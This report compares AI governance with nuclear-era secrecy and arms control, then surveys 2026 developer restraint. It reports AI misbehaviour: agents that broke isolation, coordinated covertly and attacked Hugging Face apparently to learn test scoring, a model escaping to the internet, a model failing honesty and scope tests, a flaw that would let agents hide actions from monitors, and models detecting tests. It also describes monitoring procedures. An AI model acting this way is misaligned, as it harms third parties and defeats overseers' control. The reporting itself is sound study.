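- International security: arms races, deterrence and non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction to AI, suggesting that rival states might not try for dominance if each could sabotage the other's computing centres.
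- International agreements: mostly the IAEA and arms-control treaties, and how inspectors check that members comply.
- Domestic safety rules: the oversight, liability law and accident reporting that governments developed for nuclear power.

Hatz argues that many writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons do not need the two to be alike, because they are not looking for a policy to copy. He is replying to critics, who often object that the two are too different to compare. Some writers borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states. Others draw warnings from the history. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, so an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. Still others use the history to argue that bold ideas, such as an international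 monopoly over computing power, are at least worth discussing, since American officials once seriously considered giving up their atomic monopoly.

This is a useful description of what the authors do, but weak evidence that they are right to do it. Hatz chose works whose authors had looked to nuclear history for lessons, so her sample probably left out sceptics who found none. She also does not report how many of the 43 works use the analogy for each purpose. The most doubtful use is making bold ideas respectable. The Baruch Plan shows that a government can seriously propose something drastic, but the negotiations over it failed within about six months.

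### Szilard's record and the spies

Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard because people worried about AI had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. She wrote her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of her conclusions, *New report* (2015), Szilard predicted a good deal correctly but had mixed success in acting on his predictions.

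Leo Szilard's patent on the chain reaction was kept secret, but this achieved little because other physicists came up with the same idea. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* quotes Grace's account that the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret and that the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before physicists learned of fission. After hearing the news in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. A laboratory that withholds a machine learning method faces the same problem, since it can't stop others from publishing a related result that makes the method obvious.

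Grace concluded that Szilard's campaign against publication led physicists to withhold many sensitive results and probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events could have gone. She added that this may have made little difference, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. MIRI says most of this effort ended in 1939, when Joliot refused to hold back his paper. That seems too early, since Fermi withheld his results on carbon and Turner his on plutonium the following year.

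Ord doubts that secrecy would protect an AI project for long. Only the Soviet Union had much success in spying on a rival's bomb programme, but by one Soviet estimate its agents collected about 10,000 typed pages. By Ord's dates, a summary of the British report on the bomb reached the Soviets about two months after its completion, and about two years after the Americans isolated plutonium, the Soviets learned that reactors could make it. He estimates that key ideas would probably leak after two months to two years, even from a project with the security of Los Alamos.

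Ord used this range to answer people who suggest building more powerful AI first and leaving work on safety and control until just before it reaches strong general intelligence. He argued that rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety. He concluded that researchers must work on safety and on more capable systems at the same time.

His advice is sound, although the range covers very different situations. Two years is a long time in machine learning: OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 16 months. A developer with a two-year lead could do useful safety work, but one with a two-month lead could do very little, and neither would know in advance which it had. Ord also admits that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, including many communist sympathisers in British universities and a wartime alliance that made sharing harder to distinguish from stealing.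 He suggests that a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leaks.

The Soviet Union still took four years to test its first bomb after Fuchs passed on the plutonium design. Someone who stole model weights would avoid most of that wait, so Ord's argument applies more strongly to finished models than to ideas.

### What publication and concealment gave away

Ord's history includes open publications that rivals overlooked. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal, and German physicists apparently did not notice. Soviet researchers also missed the American paper on neptunium, which had alarmed physicists in 1940, until their spies drew attention to plutonium three years later. Ord acknowledges in a footnote that these cases count against his suggestion that withholding Fermi's graphite result probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy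 water. The cases also suggest that a dangerous paper does the most harm when readers already know what to look for.

Removing information sometimes revealed its importance. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, in which a fission product absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Researchers who delete a method from an online preprint run the same risk, because copies of the earlier version usually survive.

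Ord thinks that one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb would work. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might fail, and Hiroshima removed the doubt. An AI company gives away this kind of secret whenever it demonstrates a new ability, even if it publishes nothing about how it trained the model. Withholding the training details may slow rivals who need them, but it can't stop those rivals from deciding to try.

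### What secrecy did to decisions

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied how secrecy affected the US government between 1943 and 1951. They found that control of information gave General Groves, the head of the bomb project, extraordinary influence. He persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Szilard and two senior government advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, correctly expected the Soviet Union to find enough uranium and build a bomb fairly soon, but security rules stifled them.

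Military planners also didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had, because the number was one of the government's closest secrets. In January 1946 one committee drew up a plan that required 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

Secrecy also affected trust. When news of Soviet spies broke in February 1946, the public had little information and became alarmed, and support for international control fell. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to think through a decision, and that it is often incompatible with cooperation, partly because people not in on the secret tend to favour cooperation more. They allowed for exceptions, such as private talks in which governments can make concessions that a hostile public would punish. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum post, adds that secrecy might make AI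 systems more opaque and that measures against spies could drive scientists out of conscientious projects.

Because this evidence comes from a military project that kept facts from its own government, it counts less heavily against voluntary review like that of Breit's committee. The closest modern parallel is a company keeping its tests of a dangerous model secret. Executives could then overrule worried staff by citing results that nobody outside the company can check, much as Groves won arguments by pointing to his opponents' ignorance.

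### Chips as uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the strongest structural comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. A government that controlled the chips could therefore limit who trains such models without censoring research papers.

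Nuclear history gives some support to the idea of controlling chips. Ord calculates that separating uranium-235 took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work took 8 per cent. Chips are a large part of the cost of a frontier model, so controls on them would target an expensive step, as controls on fissile material did.

| Point | Uranium for a bomb | Chips for a frontier model |
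|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive, and leaves traces that inspectors can sample | No radiation, though a large computing centre uses a conspicuous amount of power |
| Supply | Ore in many countries, enrichment in few | A handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips |
| Civilian demand | Large, but most power reactors use fuel too weak for a bomb | Very large, and for the same chips |
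| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as training methods improve |
| Making a second one | Takes as much material as the first | Takes only a copy of the weights |

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium. The data centres that train the largest models are nonetheless difficult to hide, while a uranium centrifuge plant can be fairly small. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, argued that governments could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as some successful nuclear treaties if they focused on chips and developed verification methods early. But no inspector would find a doctoral student retraining a downloaded model on a few processors, so monitoring chips works much better for large companies than for individual researchers.

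The supply of chips looks easier to control than the supply of uranium ore. Groves could not gain control of the world's uranium because the metal is fairly common, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States used this concentration in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The advantage may not last, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, just as the Soviet Union had a reason to search for uranium in East Germany.

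Civilian demand is a bigger problem. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, whereas the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged about 80 per cent, so an inspector can usually tell fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment. Chips have no such grades, and the same processor can search for a new antibiotic or train a model to break into computers. In one of the studies in Hatz's review, Alan Hickey draws on a 1987 missile treaty to argue that verification depends on distinguishing permitted systems from restricted ones. For AI, this would mean examining what the chips are doing, which companies would resist because it could expose their own secrets and their customers'.

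However good a bomb's design, a chain reaction still needs a minimum mass of material. In machine learning, better methods and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of a given ability, as Karpathy's cheap copy of GPT-2 showed. A limit on chips can therefore delay a group in reaching the abilities of the latest models without stopping it from reaching those of last year's.

The most serious difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be copied without a second training run. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and an identical bomb would have needed another 64. Sastry and colleagues recognise that copying could undermine controls on hardware. Chips would still limit how many copies someone could run at once, but that limit matters much less for a person who needs one answer about a pathogen than for a large operation such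 as a national surveillance system.

If chips stay scarce, a paper on how to train a frontier model is less dangerous, because most readers could not get enough chips to follow it, but a file of weights is more dangerous, because it lets them avoid the shortage. The uranium comparison therefore supports being fairly relaxed about publishing methods and strict about releasing weights. Most researchers surveyed by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in 2019 held a similar view.

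### Which objections succeed

The most common objection to nuclear comparisons is that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of military device. This defeats any attempt to copy Restricted Data, because a similar rule for capable models would cover a large share of university computing and the software industry, and nobody could enforce it without great damage. The objection limits narrower controls but doesn't rule them out. The government could restrict experiments designed to help a model evade its safeguards, or data on how viruses spread, without treating all machine learning as a weapon.

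Another objection is that private companies build AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Zaidi and Dafoe put this first in their list of differences. Public funding, the tool that worked best in biology, is weaker in AI because companies can pay for their own research. Governments can still control private work by law. American companies have been able to run nuclear reactors under government licence since 1954, and a legislature could require licences for large training runs too. It would be harder to ensure that officials know enough to judge the applications.

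Critics also point out that experts disagree about the danger and that AI has had no Hiroshima. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty, because governments seldom accept intrusive inspection to prevent something they regard as speculative. It is a much weaker objection to restraint in research. Physicists stopped publishing on fission five years before Hiroshima, and some who had dismissed Szilard's fears cooperated once the war in Europe had begun. Even Hiroshima was not enough to produce agreement on international control. Researchers need some shared reason to act, but a threat they expect can provide it.

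Zaidi and Dafoe mention a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that critics cite less often. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more of them add little, which makes it easier to agree on limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. That would make a rival's restraint tempting to exploit, which is a good reason to expect voluntary pauses to be short unless competitors also pause.

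Hatz defends studying nuclear history, and she is persuasive because working out exactly why the IAEA's methods would fail for software is a useful way to decide what inspectors could check instead. Her reply does not justify applying nuclear policies to AI, since she agrees that this would require close similarity between the two fields.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not make nonproliferation the main approach to AI even if governments could enforce it. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain a powerful model, through controls on chips, licences or a ban on releasing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering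 from misuse, whoever has the models. They also warn that drastic measures meant to contain a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society. Downes, a writer on education and technology, summarises three further objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

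The claim that controls are brittle is too strong for nuclear weapons but about right for AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has relied on inspections, export rules, security guarantees and the difficulty of enrichment, and it survived failures in India and Pakistan. If an AI model's weights were leaked or published, control over that model would be lost permanently.

The objection that harms have not been demonstrated is stronger when mistakes are recoverable, because waiting for evidence is then sensible. Physicists who feared a German bomb could not wait for a demonstration, and neither could a committee considering a more transmissible flu virus. Resilience also works better against software flaws, which defenders can often fix quickly, than against pathogens.

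Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires action and money from many more people than nonproliferation does. They expect governments that neglect resilience to end up imposing more burdensome and less effective restrictions. The concession is important because hospitals and local governments are often slow to fix even well-known flaws in their computers. Temporary limits on the most dangerous releases could give them time, but only if they used it to improve their defences.

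The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that it is deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool. However, it accepts that the policy conclusions of *AI as Normal Technology* may be correct, because slowing down would hold back defence while adversaries improved their attacks. How powerful someone expects AI to become therefore doesn't determine whether they will support controls on it.

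*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate when the danger is great enough. Those agreements limited missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. A treaty on large computing centres might work in a similar way, but satellites cannot count copies of a model.

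*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests, based on the failure of the Baruch Plan and the later creation of the much weaker IAEA, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. This fits the evidence on research better than a Manhattan Project for AI does, but enforcement of this kind needs a clearly defined object. The IAEA could start with a material that inspectors could weigh. The nearest equivalents in machine learning are a training run above a stated size, a restricted dataset and unreleased model weights.

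## What AI developers held back, 2025–2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld some functions of their most capable models from the public, and OpenAI stopped training other models for weeks at a time. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared convincing fakes, but the main worry in 2026 was models that could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks on them. A norm of restraint has to be shared across a field, but these were mostly decisions by a few companies about their own products.

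### Limited access to Mythos and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic released an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 150 organisations instead of putting it on general sale, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The company limited access because the model was so good at finding security weaknesses, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The early users included the US government.

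In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards but kept Mythos 5 restricted. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that the company withdrew models of this class worldwide after a US export control order, so for a time the government decided who could have them. Fable 5 was back on sale by the autumn.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how the arrangement worked in November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. In Fable, additional software blocks high-risk security tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Organisations that need the full abilities can apply to one of two verification programmes, for security work or for life sciences. These programmes resemble the credential checks that Wybitul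 proposed in 2025. Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the security programme, through a product that scans their code for flaws.

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra followed from the company's written Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when told only the goal. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had.

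OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. OpenAI limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. It also trained the ordinary version to refuse forbidden security work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with such work, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, so the protection also depends on separate software that monitors for misuse and on OpenAI's willingness to close accounts.

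### Pauses and a cancelled release

In July OpenAI's agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks, broke into the systems of the model distributor Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

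In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Meanwhile the company had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). Alignment means that a model does what its developers intend and stays under human control. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

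Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks in August. It also halted security tests with outside companies. At the end of November it announced a longer delay, a story broken by Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Axios, 2026). InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) says that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it said that no security incident had caused the delay.

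| What the company held back | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos models' security and biology functions (Anthropic) | From April | Open to verified organisations, and to business customers through the code scanner |
| Astra's most advanced security functions (OpenAI) | From September | Testers only at launch, with wider access for defenders to follow |
| Training of the most capable models (OpenAI) | July to August, and September | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
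| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Late September | Scrapped, and followed by GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Higher-risk training environments (Anthropic) | August | Pause lasted several weeks |
| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | From November | Due in January 2027 |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, adds that Anthropic had put new frontier releases on hold until it could better detect misuse. The limits on access have lasted much longer than the pauses in training, most of which ended within a few weeks. This would be expected of companies with close competitors, since they can earn money from a restricted model but not from a training run they have not started.

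### The Hugging Face breach

Zunger wrote in 2018 that computing should change before it had its own Hiroshima. The closest event so far is the breach of July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

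In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the breach as one of his two reasons for slowing down, although he said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This was his own forecast, and Anthropic competes with the company that had the accident. He also noted that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

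OpenAI changed a good deal in how it runs experiments. Before July it had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents inside the company and on its main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
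2. Those investigators examine what the model did, its recorded reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and pages the safety, security and research teams if a serious boundary violation seems likely.
4. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Because these changes are expensive, they are better evidence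 that the company learned a lesson than a statement of principles would be.

They did not change who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Astra went on sale less than eight weeks after the breach. The September escape came after the first round of repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

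In the breach, a laboratory lost control of its own experiment, whereas the bomb and poison gas are supposed to illustrate the misuse of published results by outsiders. Berg and his colleagues had the same kind of danger in mind at Asilomar, and the remedies for the breach (better isolation, more monitoring, stopping when something goes wrong) resemble the biosafety rules that followed the meeting. Biologists began to take deliberate misuse seriously only 25 years later, after a different set of shocks. The AI companies, however, were already restricting access because of misuse in April, three months before the breach, so fear of what the models might do came first, as it had for the physicists of 1940.

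### "Pacing the Frontier"

The incidents led to a campaign around an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," which had more than 1,100 signatories when it launched. Amodei used the phrase in his September essay and linked to the letter's website. Signing a letter takes little effort, and the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons did not lead to a treaty even though far more robotics and AI researchers signed it. Amodei's essay had more weight because he was committing a company.

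He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators continuous access like that of its employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

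Amodei thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In 2026, he argued that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, since models by then misbehaved in ways they could study. This is a better case for delay than most of the historical ones. In 1935, Szilard could say what he wanted to prevent by keeping research secret, but not what physicists would do with the time.

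*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on models that help to build their successors, and a link between progress in capability and progress in safety. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that, for the speed limit, he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next, and compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own trial would use a 14-day wait.

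Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* compares the worried companies and the unworried governments to "Oppenheimer vs Truman". The comparison works well for who holds more power but poorly for what the scientists could do by themselves, because Oppenheimer could not stop the hydrogen bomb, whereas Amodei could postpone his own company's next model without asking the President.

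Critics attacked the plan from both directions. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objected to a strategy that requires the company to stay near the front of the race to set an example. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker complained that Amodei had not said who would control the regulators, and that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. This last complaint is familiar and reasonable, but it is more about how to write the law than whether to have one.

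### Pledges withdrawn, money and the President

Companies have also dropped promises. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove a 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons, made after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors.

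Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. A company that slows down when it chooses to is still much less dependable than one that has said in advance when it must, so the delay does not show that the pledge was unnecessary. Amodei himself made this point about the whole industry when he argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

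Commercial motives are hard to separate from caution. OpenAI regarded sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A product that only approved customers can buy may also command a high price. Limiting access hinders distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The company's share price rose about 9 per cent on the day it announced the delay to its next model. One day's trading does not show why investors bought, but it suggests they did not see the delay as a serious loss.

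Self-interest cannot fully explain why developers held models back. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, it went nearly two months without its planned update during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls "a heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers. But OpenAI was clearly still competing, since it released the replacement just days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

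President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. In 1940 an American admiral had himself suggested the physicists' restraint, which was meant to keep a weapon from Germany, whereas in 2026 Trump thought that restraint would weaken the United States against China.

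### How much time withholding buys

A company that restricts a model can delay misuse only until someone offers the same abilities without restrictions. That delay ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can deny access to a user who already has the file. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

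Based on the Institute's range, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, counting from the limited release in April. An equivalent of Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, would appear between January and April 2027. By this estimate, each restriction gives defenders about half a year.

These dates could be too early or too late. The estimates describe earlier models, most of which anyone could pay to use, and a developer of open-weight models could learn from their answers. A model that few people can query is harder to copy in this way, so withholding it may lengthen the gap. Amodei's figure is also longer. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Models with equal test scores also may not perform equally well against a real target. On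 the other hand, a thief who stole the weights would have the model's abilities immediately, and a competing company might sell similar abilities with weaker safeguards. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

How defenders use a head start matters more than its exact length. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that his team had used successive Claude models during 2026 to find flaws in the Firefox browser, and that each round left fewer and subtler ones. That is the intended effect of a head start, but Mythos 5.2 found flaws at about twice the rate of the version before it, so the repairs made with one model did not leave the browser safe from the next.

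Most software has fewer people looking after it. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. The developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not issue a new version until OpenAI told them. The correction therefore protected almost nobody for about eight months, which is longer than the whole gap the Institute measured.

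Delaying a training run gives a company time to make its next model safer, but it doesn't slow anyone trying to match existing models. A six-week delay uses up about a third of a four-month lead. A company that paused several times while others carried on would soon lose its lead, which is why Amodei wanted both a law covering his American competitors and tighter controls on chips for China.

### Compared with 1940 and the cryptography review

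The three episodes differ on who made the decisions and who was in a position to question them.

| | Fission papers, 1940 | Cryptography papers, 1980s | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A committee of physicists, with the agreement of journals | Authors and journals, after advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) | Company leaders, advised by their own staff, and once the US government |
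| What they withheld | Experimental results and calculations | Small parts of a few papers | Access to models, and for some weeks further training |
| Who could check | Reviewers from several laboratories | The NSA, which kept its reasons secret | Evaluators the companies let in, and government testers |
| What competitors did | Scientists in the warring countries also stopped publishing | Foreign researchers could publish freely | Some slowed down, others went on releasing |

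The physicists judged papers by people they knew, most of whom wanted the same side to win the war, whereas an AI company judges its own product and its staff have a financial stake in the result. Outside checks improved during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a third group tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic had begun to work with resident evaluators. The testers still face a difficulty that Breit did not, because suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic conceded that this makes the two models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

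Competitors agreed only in part. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they supported Amodei's September proposal. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google may have tested them thoroughly, but a common pace would require some developers to wait, and in 1939 a single refusal from Paris was enough to end Szilard's plan.

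The restraint of 2026 also covered fewer people than either of the older schemes, which were each meant for a whole field. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their own models and made changes in their own laboratories. They gave researchers elsewhere no list of results to withhold, and developers of open-weight models, whose releases determine how long any of the restrictions remain effective, had made no commitments. The leading companies now limit who may use a sufficiently dangerous model, and they have shown some willingness to stop when an experiment goes wrong. But a doctoral student who found an inexpensive way to give a downloaded model the same skills would still have had no one to consult before publishing the method.
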